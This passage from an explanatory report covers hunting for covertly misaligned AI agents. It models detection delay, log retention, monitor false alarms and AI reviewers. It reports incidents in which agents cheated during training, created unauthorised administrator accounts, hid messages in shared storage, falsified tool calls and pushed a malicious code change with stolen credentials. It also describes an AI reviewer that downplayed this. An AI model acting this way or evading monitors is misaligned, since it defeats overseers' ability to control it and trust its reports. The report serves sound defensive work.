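The first act can fall anywhere between two hunts, so the next hunt comes *T*/2 days later on average. It finds the agent with probability *s*. If it fails, the retailer is back where it started and must hunt again, so the mean number of hunts needed, *N*, satisfies

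*N* = 1 + (1 − *s*)*N*,

which gives *N* = 1/*s*. The first hunt comes after *T*/2 days on average, and each of the other 1/*s* − 1 hunts adds *T* days. The mean dwell time is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*s* − 1) = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2).

The table applies this to some illustrative schedules, counting a month as 30 days and a quarter as 90.

| Hunts | Sensitivity | Mean dwell time from the first covert act | Chance of still being hidden after 360 days |
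|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 50% | 45 days | 0.02% |
| Monthly | 20% | 135 days | 7% |
| Quarterly | 50% | 135 days | 6% |
| Quarterly | 20% | 405 days | 41% |
| Quarterly | 100% | 45 days | 0% |

Monthly hunts that each miss half of the misaligned agents leave them undetected for the same average time as perfect quarterly hunts. But the perfect quarterly hunts would catch every misaligned agent within 90 days, while one in eight would go undetected for more than 90 days under the monthly ones.

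Whether to improve hunts or run them more often depends on how sensitive they already are. If monthly hunts each have a 20% chance of finding the agent, doubling that chance cuts the mean time undetected from 135 days to 60, while hunting twice as often cuts it to 67.5. But if the chance is already 70%, hunting twice as often would halve the mean, while even raising the chance to 100% would not quite halve it.

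Alerts and hunts can also each catch agents that the other misses. With the alerts described earlier and monthly hunts at 20%, the mean falls to roughly 80 days if hunters can find the agents that alerts miss as easily as any others. That assumption is optimistic, because an agent whose acts look like ordinary work would be hard to catch either way.

### The same problem in factories and clinics

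Quality engineers derived an equivalent formula for factories decades ago. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) gives a version based on Duncan's 1956 work. Inspectors sample a production line every *h* hours, and each check has a chance β of missing a fault. Ignoring sampling time, the expected delay before detection is *h*/(1 − β) − τ, where τ is the average time from the last check to the start of the fault. When faults are rare, τ is close to *h*/2, so the delay is approximately *T*(1/*s* − 1/2), with *T* = *h* and *s* = 1 − β.

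Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi also show that a popular extension of the formula gives costs that are wrong by up to 20% for charts that combine each new sample with earlier ones, because successive results are then not independent. A hunting team that builds each month's search on the last one should be similarly careful with the simple formula.

Evidence from medical screening suggests that testing more often can help more than using a more sensitive test. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* modelled COVID-19 in a hypothetical college of 5,000 students over an 80-day term. Weekly screening with a test of 70% sensitivity led to 1,840 infections. Raising the sensitivity to 90% cut infections to 1,118, while using the 70% test every three days cut them to 379. Testing only students with symptoms, which resembles alert-driven response, led to 4,970 infections.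 *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, a review, cites work by Larremore and colleagues that also found frequency and quick results more important than sensitivity.

This partly supports frequent hunts when each one is already fairly good. But nobody can assume that a hunt for covert misalignment comes close to a test with 70% sensitivity, and at 20% the formula slightly favours better hunts over more frequent ones. The infection figures also reflect contagion, which makes each day of delay more harmful, so they would apply best to agents whose aims spread through shared notes.

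Hunts need not follow a fixed schedule either. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (De Angelis, Garg and Zhou, 2022) models an observer who watches a noisy signal and can also run an inspection, which uses resources and sometimes misses the problem. The best plan is to keep updating the probability that something has gone wrong and to inspect when it reaches a threshold. An inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability, but not to zero, and the observer goes back to watching. A run of odd but individually minor alerts is therefore a reason for an operator to bring the next hunt forward. If a patient agent produces no such signals, the probability rises only with time, and the same rule leads to evenly spaced hunts.

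### When the records expire

The hunting formula assumes that a trace stays available until someone finds it. Suppose an agent commits one covert act and then stops, and the retailer hunts monthly at a sensitivity of 20%. If it keeps logs for 90 days, three hunts can examine the trace, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

If each monthly hunt has a 20% chance of finding the evidence, and the logs are kept for about 13 months, the chance that at least one of the 13 hunts finds it is 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 94.5%. Each hunt's chance of success stays the same, so the whole improvement comes from keeping the logs longer. If the logs are kept for only seven days, the evidence is usually deleted before the next hunt, and the chance of finding it is below 5%.

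Log retention matters less when an agent acts often. An agent that acts every 10 days always has about nine acts in a 90-day log, so hunters can still catch it even though they lose its early history. An agent that acts once a year has about a 50% chance of escaping detection each time it acts, and its mean dwell time is about 425 days. If the retailer kept its logs indefinitely, that mean would be at most 135 days.

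Cancer screening has a similar window, the period when a test can detect a cancer that has not yet caused symptoms. *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* describes this period as the window of opportunity for finding the cancer early. Doctors need a more sensitive test to lengthen it, but an operator can lengthen its own window by paying for more log storage. Longer retention helps only if the logs contain the relevant activity, and a year of login records will not show what an agent wrote in a file.

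### What clean hunts prove

Suppose the retailer puts the chance that its agent is misaligned at 10%, which is again illustrative. It carries out five independent hunts with a sensitivity of 50% and clears any innocent findings. All five come back clean. A misaligned agent would escape all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the agent is misaligned falls to

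(0.1 × 0.5⁵) / (0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.35%.

That strong reassurance depends on the hunt being able to detect every kind of misaligned agent. Some may be invisible to it because they are dormant or because their covert acts leave nothing in the records that the hunters read. If 40% of the possible misaligned agents are invisible, the chance of escaping *n* hunts is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ, which never falls below 40%.

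| Clean hunts | Chance of misalignment if the method can see every kind | Chance if 40% are invisible to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.3% |

After five clean hunts, another five barely change the last column, because if the agent is misaligned, there is about a 96% chance that it is of a kind these hunts cannot detect. One clean search by a different method would lower the chance that the agent is misaligned to 3.2%, even if that method found only 30% of agents of that kind and none of the others. No number of further hunts by the original method could lower it that far.

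Safety engineers allow for this when they test equipment such as emergency shutdown valves. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish faults that a routine test can reveal from those it cannot, and warn that the second kind may stay hidden for the life of the system unless an emergency or a full overhaul exposes them. They also note that a test's "coverage" can mean either the share of faults it can reveal or the chance that it reveals a fault that is present. If a hunting method's coverage of 60% is its chance of success on each attempt, repeated hunts will eventually find almost every agent, but if it is the share of agents the method can ever find, repeated hunts will never find more than that 60%.

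Even for visible agents, repeated hunts may not be independent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients the first one missed. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends using a different test rather than repeating the same one, though it discusses confirming positive results. Five hunts that run the same queries on the same logs, with the same AI model reading them, may be only slightly more likely to find an agent than a single hunt.

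The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how a search method can fail without anyone noticing. Ships listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days, by which time the batteries had probably run out, and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later estimated that the ships had a 77% chance of detecting the beacons if they passed within range, after allowing for crash damage. The wreck was eventually found in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had apparently failed, so more listening would not have helped.

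Stone and colleagues had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map on the assumption that the beacons had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area on that map, and a sonar search found it within a week in 2011. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that the searchers would never have found it if they had ruled out that area because it had already been searched.

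The same team had also considered an aerial search that found no debris for almost six days. The team assigned a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for unknown reasons, so the failure to find debris counted for less. The calculation has the same form as the one for invisible agents. Hunters could likewise include in their estimate a chance that their method does not work at all, and they could test the method by planting harmless traces of the kind they are looking for.

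### Why reassurance has a limit

Veterinary scientists face a similar problem when they try to show that a country is free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal, so investigators state how common the infection would be if it were present and then calculate how likely they would be to miss it. Agent hunters similarly need to state how active a misaligned agent would be, because five clean hunts may be good evidence against an agent that acts every 10 days but poor evidence against one that acts once a year.

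The assumed prevalence can matter more than the amount of searching. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) assessed Australia's checks for polio, starting from a 50% chance that the country was free of it. After five years without a case, that chance rose to 96.9% on the assumption that polio, if present, would infect at least one person in 100,000. It rose to only 56.5% if polio might infect as few as one in a million, because each month of checks then had a 0.9% chance of detecting it.

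Old results also lose value because an infection can arrive after the search. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of whether three Nordic countries were free of a tapeworm, therefore allows for new introductions each year. In the Australian study, at the higher prevalence, the chance of freedom from infection was 97.8% after 10 clean years and still 97.8% after 20. By year 10, the risk of a new infection each month offset the confidence gained from another month of clean results.

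For agents, a new arrival is an aim that goes wrong during deployment. Suppose an aligned agent has a 0.5% chance of becoming misaligned each month, and the retailer hunts monthly. The formula that Watkins and colleagues use implies that the chance of misalignment just before each hunt settles at *i*/*s*, where *i* is the monthly risk and *s* is the hunt's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 50%, this is 1%, and a clean hunt lowers it to about 0.5%. With a sensitivity of 20%, it is 2.5% before the hunt and 2% after it. No number of clean monthly hunts can push the chance below those levels, and it starts to rise again as soon as the hunting stops.

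### Many copies of one model

An agent is often one of many running on the same model. If 100 copies share a hidden aim and each commits a revealing act every 10 days, together they commit 10 a day. If each act has a 5% chance of being caught, the first detection takes about two days on average, compared with 200 for a single copy. Once investigators trace the behaviour to the model, they have reason to suspect every other copy.

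*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why small tests miss behaviour that appears after release. If each task has a chance *p* of producing a behaviour, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour. A million real tasks would almost certainly include at least one case, but a monitor that catches 5% of cases would have only a 39% chance of catching any. After 10 million tasks, the monitor's chance of catching at least one is above 99%.

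Jones and colleagues also forecasted rare behaviour from small samples. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, so it cannot forecast behaviour that depends on something absent from all the test queries.

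Rare triggers can cancel the faster detection that comes from running many copies. If each of the 100 copies acts one-hundredth as often, the total number of acts is the same as for a single agent, and the mean time to the first catch is 200 days again. If the behaviour appears only when a model handles one particular customer's documents, copies that work for other customers add no chances to catch it. A trigger that occurs in one task in a billion would probably not appear in 10 million tasks.

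The calculation also assumes that misses are independent and that someone sees the reports from every copy. Copies of one model are likely to misbehave in similar ways, so a monitor that cannot recognise the behaviour in one copy may miss it in all of them. If 100 companies each run one copy, the first to catch an odd act may treat it as an isolated error. Whether having many copies makes detection easier then depends on the company telling the developer and the developer comparing reports.

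IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months, and that no real conversation triggered the most severe kind of alert. This is useful evidence against frequent, obvious misconduct, but weaker evidence against rare misconduct. If the monitor caught only 5% of serious acts, the agents could have committed up to 58 of them and still had at least a 5% chance of triggering no such alert. The monitor's true catch rate may be much higher, which would lower this limit proportionally.

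### Counting acts as well as days

Dwell time is a poor measure of harm if the harm comes from the agent's actions. With alerts alone, an agent commits an average of 20 revealing acts before someone catches it, whether it acts every 10 days or every 100. Acting less often increases its dwell time but not the average number of revealing acts.

Regular hunts change this because their timing doesn't depend on how often the agent acts. The table again uses illustrative inputs and assumes the retailer never deletes its records.

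| Defence | Acts before detection, one every 10 days | Acts before detection, one every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts alone, 5% per act | 20 | 20 |
| Monthly hunts alone, 20% sensitivity | About 14 | About 2 |

The contrast is probably too favourable to hunts, because a hunter with only one or two traces to find may do worse than 20%. But it shows a benefit that dwell time alone does not, which is that an agent that slows down to avoid alerts has less chance to do damage before a hunt finds it.

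*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, measures detection delay in agent steps rather than days. As an example of early detection, it describes a monitor that identifies the rogue step within three steps of the agent going off course. The paper cites an AI coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025 during a supposedly routine task. That was not a case of covert misalignment, but it shows that the size of a loss may depend little on elapsed time. Step counts do not reflect severity either, since reading a public web page and deleting a database each count as one step.

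In March, METR (2026) judged that one developer's monitoring would very probably catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, likely within days or weeks, although the chance of catching any single attack was much lower. Both judgements can hold because the chance of catching at least one attack rises with the number of attacks. If each attack has a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one reaches 95% after 59 attacks. A model that attacked several times a day across many copies would reach that number within weeks, whereas a lone agent that attacked every 10 days would take more than a year and a half.

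If a single act could cause unacceptable harm, such as destroying the only backup of a company's records, the mean dwell time hardly matters. The operator would need to know the chance of stopping the act before it takes effect, because a hunt that finds the trace a month later cannot prevent it. Where an agent's access allows such an act, the retailer would do better to require a person's approval or withhold the permission altogether. Hunts are better suited to harms that build up over many acts.

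## Hunting through records of what agents did

Most of the methods security teams use to hunt for human intruders carry over to AI agents. The reasoning behind them is sound, but the evidence that hunting shortens dwell time is weak. An operator with millions of agent sessions must also handle a great many false alarms.

### How hunters choose what to look for

PEAK, a hunting framework from the software company Splunk, covers three kinds of hunt: hypothesis-driven, baseline and model-assisted (Bianco and Fetterman, *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*). In a hypothesis-driven hunt, the hunter writes down a specific guess and looks for the traces it predicts. In a baseline hunt, the hunter starts with a description of normal activity and investigates whatever departs from it. In a model-assisted hunt, a machine-learning model picks out suspicious patterns or anomalies for the hunter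 to examine.

A useful hypothesis is narrow enough to test. In *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework*, Bianco narrows the broad topic of data theft to the theft of financial data through DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses. The hunter then knows which logs to collect (DNS queries from the finance department's machines) and what to look for in them (unusually large or odd queries). Bianco also suggests a time limit, and gives the example of a hunter who finds nothing in three days and concludes that the activity probably isn't happening. The limit is sensible, but the conclusion holds only if three days of searching would probably have found the activity.

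Hunters also have to choose traces that an adversary cannot easily change. Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain", first published in 2013, ranks traces by how much trouble an adversary has when defenders detect them. An intruder can rename a file or switch internet addresses in minutes, so those traces rank low. Habits rank highest because changing them means learning a new way to work.

According to OpenAI, its agents that built message boards in 2026 first wrote messages as text files, then put them in folder names after the company rebuilt the storage service. A search for text notes would have found only the first board, while a search for anything that one agent stored and an unrelated agent then looked up could have found both.

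Behaviour matters even more when the adversary uses legitimate tools. The *SANS 2025 Threat Hunting Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that 76% of organisations see state-backed attackers "living off the land", or using software already on the victim's systems. A deployed agent constantly uses tools its operator gave it, so the hunter has to look at what it uses them for.

In *A Simple Hunting Maturity Model* (2015), Bianco also proposed a scale for judging how well an organisation hunts. At level 0, staff only resolve alerts, and the organisation keeps so little data that even an expert could hardly hunt. At level 1, analysts read about new threats and search old records for signs of them. Level 2 teams regularly follow procedures that others have published, and level 3 teams write their own. At level 4, a team turns every successful hunt into automated detection, which frees its hunters to try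 something new. Levels 0 and 4 both depend heavily on automation, but a level 0 organisation waits for its alerts, which Bianco does not count as hunting however good the software is.

Bianco recommends starting at level 2. That may be harder with AI agents, because an operator will probably have to adapt procedures written for human intruders. Most procedures available in 2015 involved looking for whatever was rarest across many computers, such as a program that starts automatically on only one of them. If every copy of a model has the same hidden aim, the resulting behaviour may not be rare.

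### Does hunting shorten dwell time?

Supporters of hunting often treat its benefit as established. Security Magazine's *Organizations Investing More in Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2019), reporting on a survey by the training organisation SANS, described the methods that organisations were adopting as "key to reducing adversaries' overall dwell time". But a count of how many organisations hunt cannot measure the effect of hunting.

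The 2025 edition of the survey asked respondents how much hunting had improved their organisation's overall security. Lemon reports that 29% chose an improvement of 25%, another 26% chose 50% or 75%, and 12% saw no improvement. Lemon calls the results "powerful statistics" for organisations that haven't started hunting. These figures are opinions, mostly from people who work in security, about programmes their own organisations had paid for, and it is unclear what a 25% improvement in security would be. Only 51% of organisations formally measured whether their hunting worked, down from 64% the year before, and Lemon accepts that the industry has not settled on a good way to measure it. SANS has scheduled a presentation of its next survey for August 2027 under the title "The Hunt for Proof", and the announcement, *SANS 2027 Threat Hunting Survey Insights*, lists how to prove that hunting works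 as "a growing question".

Dwell times in Mandiant's cases fell while many organisations were taking up hunting, but automated detection and the attackers also changed over that period, so hunting may not explain the fall. Organisations that can afford hunters can usually also afford better logs and more staff, so a simple comparison between those that hunt and those that don't would exaggerate the benefit of hunting.

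Measured dwell time can rise when hunting works. Suppose a firm detects ten intrusions a year through alerts, each after 10 days. It then starts hunting and finds an eleventh intruder who has been inside for 400 days. The recorded mean dwell time rises from 10 days to about 45, although the firm is safer than before.

The best argument for hunting is therefore that some harmful activity triggers no alert, so somebody has to look for it. This is convincing, but it doesn't show how many days sooner a hunt finds such activity. Operators of AI agents could measure this more directly than most companies can. They could plant harmless traces of misconduct in the records of many groups of agents, hunt in a randomly chosen half of the groups, and compare how long the traces take to be found in each half.

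### A hunt from start to finish

In this invented case, the retailer runs 300 agents that keep their working files in one shared storage area. The hunters suspect that some agents use it to pass messages to one another.

"Agents are communicating" is too vague to test, so the hunters write: "In the past 90 days, at least one agent read a message that an agent on an unrelated task had left in shared storage." PEAK's checklist for this stage, ABLE, stands for actor, behaviour, location and evidence. Here the actor is any of the 300 agents, the behaviour is leaving and reading messages, and the location is the shared storage. The evidence is the storage service's log of who created, listed or opened each item, the items themselves, and the agents' transcripts. The hunters collect the names of files and folders as well as their contents because of what happened at OpenAI.

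Next they ask the staff who built the system to define normal use. The staff describe three legitimate patterns: an agent saves its own work, an agent hands work to the next one in an approved sequence, and many agents read the same templates. The hunters rely on the staff because misuse might be so common in the records that it would look normal. When Wijk and colleagues examined the storage area that OpenAI's agents had misused, fewer than 5% of the entries other than messages looked like ordinary use, and over 90% seemed to be connected with cheating.

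The hunters then query the log for items that one agent created and another opened or listed, excluding templates and approved hand-offs. Of 2.4 million items, 1,900 match. A reporting tool accounts for 1,650 of these, because it leaves temporary files that other agents open automatically when they search the area. The hunters set those files aside after reading a random 100 to check that they are not discarding messages.

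Two people review the remaining 250 items by hand, reading the transcripts of the agent that wrote each item and the agent that read it. They find that 190 are hand-offs that staff had approved but never listed. Another 48 are notes that an agent wrote for its own later use and other agents came across. The last 12 are messages addressed to other agents.

The 48 notes deserve some attention even though they are innocent. OpenAI found that in some training runs, agents first wrote notes into shared systems as memory or to test the system, and other agents then inferred that others were present and that they could collaborate.

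Nine of the 12 messages ask for a missing file, and three pass on a password that lets the reader change suppliers' bank details. The messages confirm the hypothesis, but they do not show that any agent is covertly misaligned, since an agent might share a password just to get a task finished. The hunters immediately report the three password messages to the incident responders, who change the password and suspend the agents that wrote or read those messages. The hunters send the other nine to the team that sets the agents' tasks, because an agent that has to ask for a file probably has a broken task. They also start a second hunt to learn whether any agent used the password.

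Before closing the first hunt, the retailer's hunters check how much it could have missed. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI. They first received about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of known steps in the attack, and OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A much simpler search, for the storage area's name followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages, produced 1,196 transcripts. To check this fuller collection, they drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the author of each. The agents found the exact action for 93 messages and probably identified the author of another six. The retailer's hunters can test their own records the same way, by trying to trace a random sample of stored items to the agents that created them.

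Finally, they turn the query into a standing alert, which notifies a person when an agent reads an item that an unrelated agent created. They add the 190 hand-offs to the approved list, exclude the reporting tool's files and run the rule on the old records. The rule would have raised 60 alerts in 90 days, about five a week, which two people can manage. They then plant a harmless message to check that the alert reaches someone. The rule does not depend on wording, so it should keep working if agents change how they write, but it cannot catch messages that travel by another route. Some of OpenAI's agents also shared files through an outside service, so the retailer's next hunt might cover network traffic.

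### Other hunts, and the records they need

| What the hunters look for | Records needed | Common innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and computing jobs with no human owner | Account lists, cloud bills, job schedules, an inventory of agents | The owner left the company, or a test was never shut down |
| Access unrelated to the task | File and database logs, task descriptions | The task was vague, or the agent searched too widely |
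| Work that is worse only on certain subjects | Finished work, quality scores, subject labels | The subject is harder, or the difference is chance |
| Reports that don't match what happened | Agents' reports and transcripts, plus logs from other systems | A log is incomplete, or two clocks disagree |

Looking for accounts and jobs without owners is the simplest of these, because it only compares two lists. It is also the best way to find a rogue deployment. At OpenAI, agents created two administrator accounts on 26 June, and responders found an unauthorised account nine days later, after the service had failed. During the cleanup on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A daily check of accounts against named owners might have exposed the first two within a day. But this check can't detect an agent that does harm through its own approved account.

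Hunters can look for access unrelated to an agent's task, the kind of evidence the FBI overlooked in Robert Hanssen's search logs. With agents, it is hard to judge what a task requires. An agent asked to "find out why payments are late" might reasonably open hundreds of files. The hunt works better when limited to a few valuable records that very few tasks should involve, such as suppliers' bank details.

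To find an agent that does worse work on certain subjects, hunters need statistics as well as logs. Suppose an agent makes errors in 4% of its tasks overall but made 10 errors in 100 tasks that concerned one supplier. If its true error rate for that supplier were 4%, it would do this badly or worse about 0.7% of the time, so a hunter who checks 200 suppliers should expect one or two such results by chance alone. The hunter should treat the result as a hypothesis and test it on fresh tasks, or rerun the old ones with the suppliers' names swapped.

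Comparing an agent's account of its work with independent logs is the most direct test for concealment. It would have helped at OpenAI, where some agents had falsified tool calls. Wijk and colleagues had no independent record of each command, so they used an AI model to search the transcripts for signs of tampering. Their first search for deception missed the falsified calls, and a later search specifically for tampering still missed some. A log from the machine that ran the commands would have shown the mismatch even where the transcript looked normal.

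### Groundwork

All four hunts depend on preparation. In SANS' 2026 survey, 50% of respondents named data quality as a barrier to hunting, ahead of skilled staff at 45% and budget at 42% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem*).

An operator first needs an inventory that lists every agent with its model, permissions, task and responsible person. Each agent should also have its own account. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the storage service, so a record of the credential's use did not by itself identify which agent had used it.

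Long retention gives each trace more chances to be found and lets hunters return to old records when they learn of a new kind of misconduct. Those records have to be complete enough to use. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time. In tests, the estimates were usually within a minute, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Resets of the agents' working environments had also erased perhaps 3% to 4% of the activity.

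The operator should store the records where agents can add entries but cannot change or delete them. OpenAI copied its message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator powers over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. If the service had copied each message to a separate system as it was posted, they could have checked the board against those copies.

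### Searching old records with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and test runs. This was a hunt because no alert had flagged those runs and the reviewers knew from the incident what behaviour to look for.

The review found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also became more likely to probe the systems around them. In one example from training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there. Training rewarded this, which can make such behaviour more common.

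In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. An alert based only on the number of unauthorised messages would have missed this rise. Hunters should therefore record how serious each finding is and compare the results of successive hunts.

OpenAI could do all this because it had kept the runs. The review is good evidence that old records can contain clear signs of misconduct that nobody recognised at the time. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar misconduct, because the reviewers improved their methods on behaviour they already knew about. Searching old data for a newly described threat is level 1 on Bianco's scale, and developers' incident reports supply the hypotheses, so it is a realistic first hunt for any operator that keeps its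 transcripts.

### Monitors that score every transcript

A transcript monitor is an AI model that reads the record of each session and scores how suspicious it looks. It applies the same general test to every transcript, usually one at a time, whereas a hunt tests one specific idea across many transcripts and other records. A monitor can cover far more sessions, but each of the retailer's nine requests for missing files would have looked harmless alone, and the hunters learned more by seeing who had read them.

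*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied how well black-box monitors detect scheming, which it defines broadly as deceiving humans while pursuing misaligned goals. These monitors saw an agent's messages, tool calls and results, but not its chain of thought. The researchers left that out because reasoning text can be misleading or unreadable, and future models may not produce any. Each monitor scored every transcript from 1 to 10.

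Real scheming is too rare to supply enough examples, so Storf and colleagues had AI models write 2,000 artificial transcripts, half of them showing misconduct, and used these to choose and improve the monitors' instructions. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts from agents working in realistic computing environments. In half of these, the agent had been given a secret second task, such as forwarding sensitive emails while it arranged a meeting. An automatic check confirmed that the agent had completed it, and the researchers removed the secret instruction before the monitor saw the transcript.

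Monitors tuned only on artificial transcripts picked up real signs of misconduct in the test. Trying a range of simple instructions worked as well as much more elaborate tuning, and further tuning made the monitors overfit the artificial examples without improving the test results. This suggests that a basic monitor is worth having, and that an operator's further time may be better spent on hunting than on more tuning.

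The test was easier than real use in some ways. The agents were following an instruction to misbehave, the secret tasks were egregious, and the study left out the roughly 49% of attempts that failed. Half of the transcripts were bad, which makes a monitor look far more useful than it would be if one session in 100,000 were bad. Storf and colleagues recognise this problem, so they focus on performance at low false-alarm rates. But the range they highlight extends up to 20%, and even a rate of 0.1% can produce more false alarms than reviewers can check.

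### Eight real cases among a thousand false ones

Suppose an operator has a million sessions on record, 10 of them bad. Its monitor catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It therefore flags 8 bad sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a bad session. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each flag would need about 250 hours to get through them all. A greater danger than the time required is that the reviewer may start dismissing flags without reading them properly after several hundred false alarms.

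A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Raising sensitivity to 100% would catch two more real cases, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false alarms. An operator that cannot improve the monitor can still change how it uses the flags.

The operator could require a second piece of evidence, such as a check of each flagged session against network logs, using a test that confirms 75% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. Hunters could also test a narrower hypothesis. If they care most about payments, they can examine only the 20,000 sessions in which an agent had access to payments. For the table, five of the 10 bad sessions are assumed to be in that group.

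| Method | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on all sessions | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Monitor, then a check against network logs | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Monitor on sessions with access to payments | 4 | 20 | 17% |

Each method misses some real cases in order to produce a list short enough for people to read. The figures for the second check also depend on the two tests being wrong about different cases. If the monitor tends to flag security work because it resembles an attack, the network logs may look odd for the same reason. If the second test confirmed 30% of the false alarms, 300 would remain.

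Grouping flags by agent can help without discarding any sessions. Suppose the million sessions come from 1,000 agents with 1,000 sessions each, and one agent is responsible for all 10 bad ones. An innocent agent receives about one false flag on average, and the misaligned agent about nine flags. If false alarms fall at random, only about one innocent agent in 12,000 would reach seven flags, so the misaligned agent would probably be at the top of the list. Grouping works much less well if the bad sessions come from 10 different agents. It also works much less well if some innocent agents do work that the monitor consistently flags, so hunters should compare agents that do similar jobs.

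### Can AI reviewers do the reading?

Operators will want AI models to review the flags, and may have little choice when transcripts are long. Wijk and colleagues spent six days studying about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, using about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI supplied free, or around $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing the 1,008 flagged sessions in the example would cost about $300,000. Ordinary sessions should cost much less to review, because many of OpenAI's transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read).

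The investigators say they could not have finished the work in the time they had without AI, but they had to rely on it more than they wanted. The AI reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only part of it. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

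Some errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents had approved it. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

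The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them and were not confident they would have noticed. An operator that uses a model to review other copies of itself has the same problem.

Using a reviewer from a different developer should reduce the risk that it shares the agent's hidden aim. It may still share the agent's blind spots, since developers train their models on much of the same text. An operator can measure this overlap by testing two reviewers on the same 100 known cases. If each misses 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, they will have about four misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second reviewer adds little. Storf and colleagues worried about shared blind spots when they used AI models to filter their artificial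 transcripts, because a filter with the same weaknesses as the monitor would throw out exactly the cases the monitor could not recognise. They told the filter what misconduct to expect in each transcript, so the filter only had to confirm that the misconduct was there.

People should also read a random sample of what the AI reviewers have cleared. If they reread 60 cleared flags and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. That still allows for up to 50 mistakes in 1,000 flags, which could include all eight real cases. Sampling helps even less with sessions the monitor never flagged. In the example, the monitor missed two bad sessions among nearly a million, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of containing either.

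Planted test cases deal with this better because the operator knows the right answers. The operator can copy real sessions, add a covert act to each, and mix them with the sessions under review without telling the reviewers. If the AI reviewer finds 40 out of 50, its sensitivity to such cases is probably between about 66% and 90%. The operator should also plant innocent but odd-looking sessions, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by flagging everything. The result applies only to the kind of misconduct in the planted cases. A reviewer that catches most password thefts may miss most cases where an agent does slightly worse work for one supplier, so the operator needs separate test cases for each hypothesis.

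## Looking for an agent that has not yet acted

A dormant agent leaves nothing incriminating in its records, so hunters have to examine the model itself or give the agent an opportunity to act. Either approach could expose it before its first covert act.

Researchers have tested both approaches almost entirely on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour themselves, because otherwise they would not know the right answer. Aims that arise by accident in training may look different, so the test results may not carry over to them.

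### Decoys

In ordinary network security, a decoy might be a password file on a server, with a login that opens nothing and alerts the defenders when anyone tries it, or a folder of fake design drawings that nobody needs for work. Most events in a server's logs have several possible explanations, but nobody has a work reason to use the fake login, so a single attempt is worth investigating. A decoy also works against intruders whose methods no detection rule describes.

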